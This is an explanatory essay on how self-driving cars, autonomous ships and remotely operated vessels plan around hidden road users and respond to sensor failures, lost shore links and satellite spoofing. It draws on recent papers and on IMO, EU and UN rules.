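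A map can avoid this choice by keeping unknown space separate. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, start with the whole area that matters to the car, Ω. They subtract the space F that the car has observed to be free and the space B that visible road users occupy. What remains is the unresolved space O:

O = Ω \ (F ∪ B).

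A hidden car or pedestrian can only be in O. An area belongs in F only if the sensors would have detected a road user there, so if the camera has failed, an empty picture does not make the area free.

Observations lose their value as they age. Suppose the ferry's radar shows no boats within 200 metres and then fails, and the fastest boats in the harbour travel at five metres per second, or about ten knots. After one second, a boat could be five metres inside the clear circle, and after 40 seconds it could have reached the ferry. The software can keep using the last radar picture for a short time, but it must shrink the radius of the clear area by five metres every second.

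The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, must allow for whatever may be in the unknown space. A common method is to place an imaginary road user, or phantom, at the edge of each blind area and check that the vehicle could avoid it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, calculate everywhere phantom vehicles could reach and use the result to keep updating the car's speed limits.

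### How visibility limits speed

The simplest phantom is a stationary obstacle just beyond the furthest point the car can see. To be safe, the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see.

Let v be the car's speed, r its reaction time, b its braking deceleration and d the length of the clear view. During the reaction time, the car travels v × r. Braking to a standstill then takes v ÷ b seconds at an average speed of v ÷ 2, which adds v² ÷ (2b). The car is safe if

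v × r + v² ÷ (2b) ≤ d.

Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √(b²r² + 2bd) − br.

With a reaction time of one second, braking of six metres per second squared and a clear view of 30 metres, the limit is √(36 + 360) − 6, or 13.9 metres per second. This is about 50 km/h. The car travels 13.9 metres before it starts braking and 16.1 metres while it brakes. With a clear view of 15 metres, the limit falls to 8.7 metres per second, or about 31 km/h. A slippery road that halves the braking force lowers all the limits:

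| Clear view | Highest speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 14 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 15 m | 31 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 30 m | 50 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 60 m | 77 km/h | 58 km/h |

The same formula works for the ferry. Suppose it takes two seconds to react and then slows by 0.1 metres per second every second. At two knots it needs about seven metres to stop, so a collision-avoidance system that reacts at ten metres is adequate. At four knots it needs about 25 metres, and the same system would act too late.

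The clear view is often shorter than it looks. A driver may see 200 metres of open road, but if a pedestrian could step out from behind a van ten metres ahead, the clear view is only ten metres, which limits the car to about 23 km/h.

Vehicles need more room to stop for oncoming traffic because both use up the gap between them. On a single-track lane with a clear view of 30 metres, two cars that brake equally well have 15 metres each, so neither should exceed 31 km/h. If the other driver does not brake, the oncoming car will hit the automated car even after that car has stopped, so the automated car would also need somewhere to pull aside.

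### Why false alarms are usually the cheaper mistake

A car approaching a blind corner can make the mistake of slowing down when nobody is there, or of keeping its speed and hitting someone.

Suppose slowing down at a corner delays a passenger by five seconds, worth about 3p at £20 an hour, and prevents a collision that would cost £300,000. Slowing down is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision at full speed is above 0.03 ÷ 300,000, or one in ten million. If the chance is one in 100,000, keeping the speed up costs an average of £3 per corner, 100 times as much as slowing down, even though the precaution is unnecessary at 99,999 corners out of 100,000.

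*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions between driverless Waymo cars and hidden road users from October 2023 to April 2024. In San Francisco, one Waymo car collided with a passenger car hidden by a city bus, and another struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. In Phoenix, a stopped SUV hid a vehicle that was turning left across the Waymo car's path. The injuries were minor, and Waymo's reports to the US road safety regulator did not assign blame.

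Because a collision would do far more harm than a short delay, slowing down can be the right choice even when nobody knows the exact risk. After a sensor failure, the chance of a collision at the corner might be one in 10,000 or one in a million. Both are well above one in ten million, the threshold for slowing down, so the car should slow down either way.

A more expensive precaution needs a higher risk to justify it. Suppose the car stops in its lane and waits ten minutes for help, delaying 20 people. At £20 an hour, their lost time is worth about £67, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of the collision it would prevent is above about one in 4,500. At one in 100,000, the car should slow down but not stop. This calculation leaves out the danger that another vehicle will run into the stationary car, which further weakens the case for stopping. A coal-cutting machine endangers nobody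 by standing still, so it is easier to justify cutting its power at once. In other plants a sudden shutdown is hazardous or very expensive, so operators may be allowed a limited time to make repairs first.

### Can a machine that assumes the worst still move?

Applied literally, the presumption of danger would stop almost all traffic. On a street lined with parked cars, a child could be hiding two metres ahead at any moment, and the formula then allows about 6 km/h. If the child could be half a metre ahead, the limit is below 2 km/h. Even space that looks empty is never certain to be empty, because sensors sometimes miss things in plain view. A robotaxi that stops because of such doubts obstructs everyone behind it. Tan and colleagues call it unsafe to treat unseen space as free, but needlessly conservative to assume that every blind spot is occupied.

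Designers can reduce this caution by assuming limits on what a hidden road user could do. Suppose a hedge runs alongside a car's path, 4.5 metres away, and pedestrians walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second. Anyone who steps out from the hedge needs at least three seconds to reach the path. In that time, a car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres, and it can stop in 30. If the pedestrian is heading for a point more than 30 metres ahead, the car can stop. If the point is closer, a car five metres long will have passed before the pedestrian gets there. The car therefore does not need to slow down in advance.

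This conclusion depends on the assumed walking speed. A child who runs at four metres per second reaches the car's path in just over one second. If the child is heading for a point between about 11 and 30 metres ahead of the car, the car can neither stop in time nor get past. The designer has to decide whether to plan for running children everywhere, or only near schools and playgrounds.

Past observations can rule out more possibilities. If a car's sensors showed a side road to be empty for two seconds before a van blocked the view, another vehicle can be behind the van now only if it could have got there without crossing the space shown to be empty. Tan and colleagues' program tests each possible position in the blind area by simulating different speeds and recent movements backwards in time. It discards the position if every simulated path passes through space that the sensors had shown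 to be empty, overlaps a visible road user, leaves the road or breaks the limits on how vehicles and people move.

The program was tested on eight traffic scenes from a Waymo dataset. With a memory of one earlier frame, it left an average of 3,735 possible positions per scene for hidden pedestrians and vehicles. With 20 earlier frames, the average fell 18%, to 3,046. The reduction ranged from 5% to 35%, depending on how much of the hidden area the car's own movement had revealed. Pedestrian positions fell by 22%, slightly more than vehicle positions, because people move less between frames and so could have come from fewer hidden places. More than four-fifths of the possible positions remained, so memory alone would not let a car drive much faster in these scenes.

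The second half of the experiment tested how much harm the remaining possibilities could do. The program searched for a hidden vehicle that would hit the car on its planned path, calculated the car's best response, and looked for the hidden movement that left the car worst off even after that response. In six scenes it found a vehicle on a collision course, and in all six the car could still avoid it. The car's score for progress and comfort fell to between 85 and 96, compared with 100 for an undisturbed drive. In the other two scenes the search found no such vehicle, although a limited search cannot prove that none exists. The results suggest that a planner that brakes for every conceivable conflict would often brake too early. But eight scenes are a small sample, and the program considered only hidden vehicles that obey traffic law, which excludes drivers going the wrong way.

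### Using probabilities

A planner could also account for how likely it is that anyone is there. A doorway outside a busy station deserves more caution than a gate on an empty industrial estate, and traffic data can help estimate the difference. But with the costs in the example above, even very small probabilities matter. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a collision at some type of corner is below one in ten million, a company would need about 30 million passes at full speed without a collision. That record would apply only to similar conditions, so it might be of little use on the day of a football match.

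Some planners handle uncertainty by simulating a sample of possible futures, but Nyberg and colleagues point out that such methods handle rare events poorly. If a hidden car is present in one future out of 1,000 and the planner samples 100 futures, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes the car. The planner would then behave as if the road were clear. It would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including the car.

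Nyberg and colleagues designed a planner that chooses the smoothest and quickest drive for the likely future, in which nobody appears. But it accepts only plans that would still let the car stop in the worst case, if somebody did appear.

### Slowing down before the crest

A simulation tested the planner on a car approaching the crest of a hill on a single lane. The car starts at 14 metres per second and aims for 15 (54 km/h). It can see 50 metres ahead at first, but only 15 metres at the crest, and it can brake at five metres per second squared. In one version the road beyond the crest is empty, and in the other a stationary car is hidden there.

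Every 0.2 seconds, the planner generates many speed profiles for the next five seconds. It rejects any that would make the car hit a visible vehicle. It also rejects a profile if, at the end of any of its stages, full braking could not keep the car clear of every position a hidden vehicle might have reached. If no profile is left, the car carries out the emergency stop the planner checked in the previous round. A safe stop is therefore always available if the assumptions about hidden vehicles are correct.

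The researchers compared three versions of the planner. The first ignored hidden vehicles, so it stayed close to the target speed and could not stop in time when the stationary car came into view. According to the sight-distance formula, a car travelling at 15 metres per second with a delay of 0.2 seconds needs 25.5 metres to stop, and this one had about 15 metres.

In the second version, the planner still ignored hidden vehicles, but a separate safety filter could override it. The filter changed nothing for the first two seconds, then braked hard whether or not there was a car beyond the crest. When there was one, the automated car stopped just in time. When the road was empty, the automated car accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again.

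The third version planned for the hidden vehicles from the start. It slowed down before the crest, so the filter did not need to intervene, and it also stopped in time for the stationary car. With a 15-metre view, the formula allows about 11 metres per second, so the safe speed at the crest is roughly a quarter below the target. A planner that accounts for the blind area must still slow down by this much, but it avoids the sudden braking, which could cause a rear-end collision on a busy road.

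Nyberg and colleagues present these results as speed curves for one simulated road, without collision rates or journey times. They also assume that the car correctly detects everything in view, and that all other vehicles are ahead and none is oncoming. To allow for missed detections, they suggest treating a narrow strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden too. The experiment shows that early slowing can replace emergency braking, but not how often a car in a real city would slow down unnecessarily.

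### Creeping forward to see more

A car at a blind junction can improve its view by moving forward slowly. Suppose a building's corner is three metres to the side of the car's sensor, and cross traffic passes three metres beyond the corner. If the sensor is s metres short of the corner, it can see 3 × (1 + 3 ÷ s) metres along the crossing lane. The view is 4.5 metres from six metres back, 12 metres from one metre back, and 21 metres from half a metre back. Most of the improvement comes just before the corner, so it makes sense to creep over the last stretch and be ready to stop.

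How far the car must pull out to see around the corner depends on where its sensor is mounted. If the sensor is on the roof, two metres behind the front bumper, the bumper is 1.5 metres past the corner when the sensor is half a metre short of it. A sensor in the front corner of the car would give the same view with much less of the car exposed.

Zheng and colleagues' method calculates an exploration path and a fallback path at the same time, so the car moves forward to look only if it also has a safe alternative. They report better safety and travel efficiency in experiments at junctions with blocked views.

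Creeping forward helps when something blocks a working sensor, but not when the sensor has failed, because the blind area then moves with the vehicle. A ferry that has lost its left-side camera could turn on the spot to point a working camera at the same water, but each view starts to go out of date as soon as the ferry turns away. If a full turn takes 40 seconds, another boat travelling at five metres per second can cover 200 metres between looks.

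## What does an autonomous ship do when it loses its sensors or its shore operators?

A car with a failed sensor can usually stop within a few seconds. A cargo ship may need a kilometre to stop, and then it starts to drift. Under IMO's Code for autonomous ships, designers should therefore choose a response to each foreseeable failure before the ship sails. The Code does not prescribe a response, so the company proposes one, such as stopping, holding position, continuing or anchoring, and the government whose flag the ship flies decides whether to approve it.

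A hypothetical 120-metre cargo ship is travelling at 10 knots with nobody on board. Its autonomous navigation system uses two radars, a set of cameras and satellite positioning. Operators in a remote operations centre follow the voyage and can take over.

### From normal operation to a contingency plan

If the ship's cameras fail on a clear morning, IMO expects the system that recognises small boats to detect that it is outside its own design limits. If the ship's envelope allows daylight sailing on radar alone, the ship is in a degraded state, like the harbour ferry. Designers have to settle this in advance, because the envelope should cover every degraded state they can reasonably foresee. The record that accompanies the ship's safety certificate has a space for listing the limits that apply in such states.

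If a power fault then stops both radars, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and should enter a fallback state. The designers define beforehand what triggers the fallback, how the ship enters it and how it recovers, and they must be able to test all of this. The fallback must not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. For example, thrusters cannot hold a ship in place after a total power failure, but an anchor with its own release can still work. The certificate record lists each fallback state, its entry conditions and any set order in which the ship tries them.

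If the fallback fails, the company turns to a contingency plan. For example, the ship might drag its anchor, drift towards the shore and need a tug. IMO wants all autonomous ships to have emergency towing gear, which must deploy remotely or automatically if there is no other quick way to deploy it.

A ship can be in an unsafe state between these steps. After its radars fail and before fallback begins, the example ship is outside its envelope at full speed, covering about 309 metres every minute. The Code sets no limit on how long this may last, but it does call for an alert when a ship detects that it needs to enter fallback, when it enters fallback, and when it leaves its envelope but cannot reach a fallback state.

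Designers cannot have the ship enter fallback for every fault, because a ship that keeps stopping is a hazard to other traffic. According to IMO, for example, a fire in a compartment with a direct link to the ship's controls may lead to fallback, but a fire confined to any other single compartment should not.

### When ship and shore lose contact

Under IMO's chapter on connectivity, the connection between ship and shore should keep its full capacity after any single failure. Two satellite terminals would not meet this goal if they shared one power supply. If capacity falls anyway, a ranking the company has drawn up in advance determines which data take priority. The operators might lose the video but keep the ship's position, heading and engine readings. The company also has to monitor the link against stated requirements, and the ship enters a fallback state "when necessary".

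Whether a ship must begin fallback when it loses its link depends on its envelope. A ship in mid-ocean with working sensors may still be inside its envelope if it is allowed to sail unsupervised for half an hour. In a harbour, the envelope may require a constant link, so fallback begins at once. The Code calls for separate connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage, so designers can make this distinction.

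A ship that has lost its link cannot send an alert about it, so the centre has to notice that the ship's regular "heartbeat" messages have stopped. IMO expects operators to know the status of the connection at their own desks. It also lists power, software and communication failures at the centre among the events that need an alert.

If the centre fails, such as through a power cut, the ship loses its supervisors while all its equipment still works. Neither the failure nor the recovery should put the ship in an unsafe state. Recovery is a danger because a second centre may have taken over. If the first centre then resumes sending commands, the ship has two controllers, the "split-brain" problem that also affects paired computers. IMO therefore rules out control from two places at once, and both the ship and the centre must show clearly who has control.

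A company that relies on a second centre as a backup has to prepare it before the first one fails. Each centre needs a certificate for every ship it operates, and a new master must have time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before taking charge. The ship still needs a fallback state for the minutes between the first centre's failure and the second centre taking over.

If someone broke into the centre, the link would still work, heartbeats would keep arriving and the commands would look genuine. IMO calls for early detection of such a breach and for a separate mechanism that safely cuts off the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state unless another location or a crew on board can take control. The company may reconnect the centre only after confirming that it is secure.

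An intruder who learns how to trigger this mechanism could force the ship into fallback whenever they choose. The fallback therefore has to be safe in the narrowest part of the route as well as in open water.

### Can the operators always take over?

Under paragraph 8.7.2 of IMO's Code, the responsible crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions. If a ship has nobody on board, nobody can take over while its link to the remote operators is down. But other chapters include provisions for disconnection, and under one of them the ship's machinery should tolerate it.

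A government could read the paragraph as requiring only that operators be trained, alert and well informed whenever the link works. On a stricter reading, somebody must be able to intervene at every moment, which means a crew on board or a ship that never leaves reliable coverage. The first reading fits the rest of the Code better. The Code says operators should have "ample time" and enough information before they take control. It also says that after a security incident, a ship that has lost communication should be able to stay in its fallback state until secure contact returns.

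The choice also affects the ship's master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and may work ashore if nobody is on board. The master cannot reach the ship during an outage, so in practice they can fulfil that responsibility only beforehand, by checking that the fallback suits the next stretch of the voyage.

A smaller problem is that paragraph 9.6.2 uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance after a failure, while IMO defines the term only for a ship that can no longer stay within its envelope. A ship that slows down after losing one of two radars would be in fallback under paragraph 9.6.2 but in a degraded state under the definitions. The difference matters to operators because entering fallback triggers its own alert and recovery procedure. The definition is the better guide, because the form for the certificate record specifies that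 fallback states apply to the ship as a whole, not to individual systems.

IMO wants governments to consider degraded states, fallback states and emergencies, as well as routine sailing, when they decide how many people a ship or centre needs. If the example ship loses its cameras, an operator may have to watch the radar continuously for the rest of the day. That person has to be on duty already when the cameras fail, so staffing only for a trouble-free voyage is not enough.

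### Ten minutes without a link

At 10 knots, the example ship covers about 3.1 kilometres in ten minutes. Whether it should travel that far unsupervised depends on where it is and which of its other monitors still work. Suppose first that only the link to shore has failed, so the ship can still detect traffic and steer around it.

In open sea, continuing is usually the best choice. A ship that needs one kilometre to stop from about ten knots, slowing at a steady rate, takes about six and a half minutes, which is more than half of a ten-minute outage. Stopping does little harm if there is plenty of room, however. A ship drifting at one knot towards shallow water ten nautical miles away has ten hours before it runs aground. Anchoring is often impossible because the water is too deep. If a ship carries 275 metres of anchor chain and needs a length of chain five times the depth of the water,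 it can anchor in no more than 55 metres.

A narrow channel leaves much less time. Suppose a ship 20 metres wide stops in the middle of a channel 300 metres wide, with 140 metres of water on each side. A sideways drift of half a knot would carry it to the edge in about nine minutes. An anchor would stop the drift, but in water 15 metres deep the ship would need about 75 metres of chain and could swing in a circle with a radius of about 195 metres. Its stern would reach the bank when the tide turned. If the navigation system can handle the bends and the traffic, the ship should usually continue slowly to a wider place and wait there.

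In port the ship moves more slowly, but it has even less space. At four knots it covers 1.2 kilometres in ten minutes, and there may be a quay or a moored ship within 200 metres. A ship with thrusters can hold its position until the link returns or a tug arrives, but a ship with only one propeller and a rudder cannot, because the rudder steers properly only when water flows past it.

| Response to a lost link | Open sea | Narrow channel | Port |
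|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Safe for hours if shallow water is far away | Aground within minutes | May hit a quay or moored ship |
| Hold position | Works with thrusters, but seldom necessary | Works with thrusters, but obstructs traffic | Usually best if the ship has thrusters |
| Continue | Usually best | Best as far as the next wide place | Only to a waiting area close by |
| Anchor | Often too deep | Prevents drifting, but may block the channel | Good in a marked anchorage |

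If both radars and the cameras fail, the link to shore is of limited use, because the operators there have no view either. Continuing soon becomes the most dangerous option, although in open sea the ship does not have to stop immediately. Suppose the last radar picture showed no vessel within 12 nautical miles, and other ships travel at up to 20 knots. Another ship could then reach it in 24 minutes if it keeps going at 10 knots, or in 36 minutes if it is stationary. That is enough time to restart a radar, provided that the last picture was complete, but a small wooden boat may never have appeared on it. In a channel with a bend one kilometre ahead, a ship coming round the bend could meet it in about a minute.

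The same ship may therefore need several fallback states in one voyage and a rule for switching between them. According to IMO, the plan for each ship should state how its fallback states vary between phases of the voyage. The ship's anchors must work automatically or remotely during fallback, and its generators must be able to support the fallback state. However, selecting a fallback state from the ship's position on the chart only works if that position is known.

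### A study of Dutch inland vessels

Remotely operated vessels already carry cargo on Dutch rivers and canals, with crew still on board. In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) examined what would happen if the wheelhouse were empty while somebody steered from shore. They did the study at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN for Rijkswaterstaat, the national waterways agency.

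The researchers began by listing everything the person in the wheelhouse does to navigate safely, then looked for tasks that could fail if that work moved ashore. They drew on documents, two visits to remote operations in Rotterdam and a meeting with shipping companies, pilots, officials, an equipment supplier and a telecommunications specialist. Too few vessels are operated from shore to provide accident statistics, so the researchers judged whether each failure was possible, not how likely it was. They identified 11 areas of risk.

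Total loss of the data link was the critical failure. The vessel would probably still have its engine engaged and might be turning, with nobody steering. Schipper and Hijdra concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel can switch automatically to a mode that keeps it in a safe position or on a safe track. This mode must last at least three minutes, the time they assume the boatmaster (the captain of an inland vessel) needs to reach the wheelhouse, understand the situation and take control. At 12 km/h, a vessel travels 600 metres in that time.

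Many inland vessels already have a track pilot, a device that steers along a preset line. The researchers did not accept this as a fallback because it cannot detect and avoid other vessels, bridges or locks, and would steer the vessel into a closed lock gate. It might work well for three minutes on an empty, straight canal.

The three-minute figure does not apply to an uncrewed ship. It works only because somebody on board is already on the way to the wheelhouse. An uncrewed ship has to stay safe without help until the link returns or a boat brings people out, which may take hours.

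Schipper and Hijdra also give more detail than IMO about the link. They saw a system with three independent data channels and recommend ending remote operation when only one is left. Two channels together should be able to carry all the data, and one alone should carry the essentials for a short time. Their list of essentials includes satellite position, rate of turn, radar, speed, and the engine and steering controls, but not video.

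If each of the three channels were independently down 1% of the time, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. At most one channel would be working for about 2.6 hours a year, so the recommended rule would interrupt remote operation much more often than the link failed. The interruptions allow an orderly handover while one channel still works.

The channels are probably not independent, though. If a hill or a gap in mobile coverage interrupts all three for one minute on every trip, a vessel making 300 trips a year spends five hours a year without a link. The researchers therefore want suppliers to survey the coverage on every waterway they intend to use.

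They also recommend an emergency button in the wheelhouse that ends remote control at once. They advise against giving the operator ashore such a button unless the vessel has an autonomous fallback, because pressing it would otherwise leave nobody in control. Without a fallback, the operator should call the boatmaster and keep steering until somebody on board takes over.

The study has little measured evidence. One supplier provided data from a 95.6-metre freighter, covering 14 changes of control and about seven hours of remote operation between September 2024 and March 2025. Six of the changes appeared to be short tests. The other eight showed no sign of an emergency just before or after the handover, but with so few cases, the true rate of trouble could still be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence). These were also managed handovers, so they show little about what happens when the link suddenly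 fails. The case for keeping somebody in the wheelhouse therefore depends on the researchers' reasoning, which is sound for a vessel with no fallback, because if the link failed, the vessel would be moving with nobody able to steer.

### Is radar a substitute for cameras?

A remote operator can also lose the camera view while the link still works. At the experts' meeting, some participants argued that the operator can then switch to radar, as crews do in fog. Schipper and Hijdra disagreed because radar easily misses small boats. Those boats should not be out in poor visibility, when only vessels that navigate by radar may sail. On a clear day they are out, and an operator without cameras has no instrument that reliably shows them.

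Dutch inland vessels sometimes agree to pass on the unusual side and signal this with a blue board and a flickering white light. In fog, they must instead keep to the starboard side of the waterway. An operator using only radar in clear weather cannot see the signal, although a radio call may replace it.

Remote operators also lose information that people on board get without instruments. A person in the wheelhouse can feel vibrations that indicate shallow water under the keel, while an operator ashore relies on the echo sounder, which measures the depth, and on camera views of the stern wave. If the echo sounder fails in daylight, the researchers would have the operator consult the boatmaster about whether to continue. If it fails in darkness, they would end remote operation, because the cameras no longer show the wave and the operator has no second source of information about the depth.

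### Missing and false satellite positions

Ships usually determine their position from navigation satellites, whose signals are very weak by the time they reach the sea. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, so the receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing is harder to notice because the attacker transmits imitation signals, and the receiver calculates a plausible but wrong position from them.

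A jammed ship can estimate its position from its last fix, its compass and its speed through the water, but this method does not detect currents. An unknown sideways current of one knot makes the estimate wrong by about 309 metres after ten minutes. That is more than the width of the example channel, but it matters little in open sea. Near land, a ship with working radar can correct the error by measuring distances to charted points on the coast.

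Spoofing can make a fallback state dangerous. Suppose the example ship has thrusters and is holding its position when the false signals begin to shift its apparent position east by half a metre per second. The control system treats the shift as drift and pushes the ship west at the same speed. After ten minutes, the ship has moved 300 metres west, while its screen still shows it in the right place.

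A ship can easily reject a sudden false jump of two kilometres in its satellite position, because at 10 knots it moves only five metres in a second. A slow false shift looks the same as drift from a current, so the ship has to check its satellite position against something the attacker does not control, such as the radar outline of the coast or the depth of the water. A fallback that relies on satellite positions should therefore have a backup that does not, such as an anchor.

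Interference can also disable several protections at once. Some satellite antennas use the ship's own position to aim at the communications satellite, so a false position may cut the link as well. Under IMO's Code, risk assessments should cover foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once, and there should be means to detect "cyber intrusion or interference". The Code does not mention satellite navigation by name, but a government could reasonably require a test with satellite positioning jammed or falsified under either provision.

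Ships also broadcast their positions to each other through the automatic identification system (AIS). Anyone with a suitable transmitter can send false AIS messages, and a navigation system that relies on them might steer a ship to avoid another that does not exist. In May 2026, IMO (2026) adopted a resolution to introduce an alternative, VDES, which adds authentication. It expects the new regulations to enter into force on 1 January 2028. Authentication helps to show that a message comes from a real ship, but a ship with a spoofed receiver will still send a false position under its own valid identity.

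### Other crews have to see the ship

A ship that has stopped safely still depends on other vessels to avoid it. On 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and X-18, an uncrewed survey craft operated by XOcean, collided at the Greater Gabbard wind farm in the North Sea. Riviera (2025), a maritime news outlet, reported that the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch had opened an investigation, but gave no cause.

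*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from the confidential reporting scheme CHIRP, may describe the same accident. The crew transfer vessel was reportedly heading into bright reflected sunlight, and those on board did not see the low-lying USV. The USV sank immediately. The crew transfer vessel was damaged but reached port.

If this account is right, the monitoring failure was in the lookout on the crewed vessel, and the uncrewed craft's link and sensors may have worked perfectly. At its top speed of 32 knots, Iceni Legend would cover 200 metres in about 12 seconds. A small craft programmed to stop whenever a situation is uncertain would have little chance of getting out of the way, so its fallback should include ways to make it easier to detect, such as lights, a radar reflector and a position broadcast.

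The IMO Code did not exist at the time, and it applies mainly to larger ships. But when IMO adopted the Code, IMO invited governments to apply it as far as practicable to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage. Governments have good reason to do so, because small survey craft are likely to meet crewed traffic often.

### When the rules become binding

IMO's Code gives no figure for how long a link may be down, how quickly a ship must reach its fallback state or how long it must be able to stay there. These limits must be set in each approval. A single worldwide limit would make little sense, since a ten-minute outage that is harmless in one place is far too long in another. But if every government chooses its own limits, two similar ships in the same strait may respond differently to the same failure. An officer on a nearby ship would not know whether the autonomous vessel ahead was about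 to stop, turn or carry on.

In December 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee is due to re-establish a working group to plan an "experience-building phase", in which governments try out the voluntary Code. IMO expects to begin work on a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

Governments could use this period to collect the missing data on how long each link outage lasts and how long each ship takes to reach its fallback state, then base the binding limits on those measurements. The voluntary Code already calls for ships to store detailed operating data for at least 30 days and to give it to the authorities on request.

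## What do driverless cars and drones do when a sensor or the remote link fails?

The European Union has had binding rules for fully automated road vehicles since 2022, ten years before IMO expects a mandatory code for ships to take effect. Cars also have a simpler fallback than ships because they can stop without drifting. But another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a busy lane, and a car that leaves the lane to stop may hit someone.

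### From a detected fault to a stop

If a robotaxi loses the camera covering the lane behind it and to its left, the European Commission's rules require the car itself to diagnose the fault and work out whether it can still do all of its driving. If the fault has little effect, the car only has to respond safely, which may mean carrying on. If a failure prevents the car from driving, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, the short drive that ends in the minimal risk condition. It must also alert its passengers, any remote operator and other road users, for example with its hazard lights.

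The lost camera falls between these two cases, because the car can still drive but cannot safely move into the left lane. The rules let the manufacturer decide how the car responds, including whether to impose temporary restrictions such as a lower top speed. The robotaxi could choose a route that needs no lane changes to the left. If a forward sensor had lost half its range, the car would slow down instead, because its safe speed depends on how far it can see.

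A car that cannot finish its trip on a motorway could brake in its lane, cross to the hard shoulder or drive to the next exit. The Commission requires it to stop in "the safest possible place" given the traffic and the road. The Commission also wants the car to brake at no more than four metres per second squared, unless the failure is severe. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h stops in about seven seconds and 96 metres. Reaching the shoulder might take 15 seconds, and driving to an exit two kilometres away takes two minutes at 60 km/h.

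Whether a car should stop at once or drive on depends largely on how long it can rely on its remaining equipment. Suppose one of its two power supplies has failed, and the other fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance of losing the second supply during a two-minute drive to the next exit is one in 300,000. Stopping in a motorway lane is almost certainly more dangerous, so the car should drive on to the exit. But if a fire or a flooded compartment caused the first failure, the second supply may last only seconds, and the car should stop at once.

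Sometimes a car's design determines where it stops after a failure. If the main computer fails and the backup software can only brake and follow the lane, the car will stop in its lane even beside an empty shoulder. An analysis for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society called this the "attainable" condition, the best that the driving system can manage within its own limits. The "expected" condition, here a stop on the shoulder, counts only the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle. A regulator who accepted every attainable stop would excuse companies for building weak backups.

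### What each manoeuvre needs

A longer manoeuvre needs more working equipment. The times below are for the motorway example.

| Response | What must still work | Time | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with restrictions | Steering, brakes and sensors for every manoeuvre still allowed | Minutes to hours | A further failure |
| Drive to the next exit | Steering, brakes, positioning and a view of all the lanes it will use | About 2 minutes | A further failure |
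| Pull onto the shoulder | Steering, brakes and a view of the shoulder and any lane in between | About 15 seconds | Hitting someone on the way |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to follow the lane | About 7 seconds | A collision from behind |

Even the shortest of these stops needs some duplicate equipment. If a car has to stop because its only brake controller has failed, it needs a second way to apply the brakes, with its own power and a computer to command it.

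The backup computer may have no sensors of its own. The main computer can send it a new stopping path several times a second, so that if the main computer fails, the backup follows the last path it received. Stopping from 50 km/h takes about three and a half seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about five metres in that time, so the stored path may no longer be clear. A simple forward radar connected to the backup would let it brake harder for an obstacle, but the backup still could not choose a new route around one.

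### Remote driving and remote assistance

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over the link. The German company Vay, for example, uses remote drivers to deliver rental cars to customers in Las Vegas. The driver needs a constantly updated picture. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds puts the car nearly three metres ahead of where the driver sees it, and during a one-second interruption the car travels 14 metres without a driver. The car must be able to stop on its own, because the remote driver cannot brake when the link fails.

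In remote assistance, the car drives itself and asks a person for advice. For example, a car stopped behind a delivery van might ask whether it may cross a solid line to get past. If the link fails, the car can wait behind the van, but it may block a fire engine while it waits. A shortage of people to answer requests has the same effect as a broken link, as when many robotaxis asked for help at once during a power cut in San Francisco.

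Late advice from a remote operator can be more dangerous than none. If the operator sees a clear road and approves a manoeuvre, but the message takes five seconds to arrive, a cyclist moving at five metres per second will be 25 metres further on by then. The car should therefore act on the approval only when its own sensors show that the way is clear, and discard it after a few seconds.

The Commission's rules allow remote assistance but not remote driving. This makes a lost link much less urgent, but if the car's own driving system fails completely, nobody can drive it remotely. Someone has to go to the car, where the rules allow manual control from up to ten metres away at up to 6 km/h.

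The rules on what a car may do after an emergency stop conflict slightly. A car may leave its minimal risk condition only once the car or an operator has confirmed that the cause has gone, but an operator may also request a slow move to a better spot, which is meant for cars that still have reduced performance. The sensible reading is that the slow move is an exception, since a car with a broken lidar could otherwise never move off a level crossing.

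### What the UN, EU and California rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents them as a way to avoid fragmented national approaches. The rules include Regulation 185, which is still legally a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will enter into force, except in countries that object or give notice that they will not yet apply it.

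The UN is still drafting guidance on where a car should stop. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements state when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it should get there or what the final state should be. Under the proposed guidance, the car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to a passage that let systems with no human fallback meet a lower standard. SAE wants every system that leaves its design range to aim for a safe place where stopping is legal.

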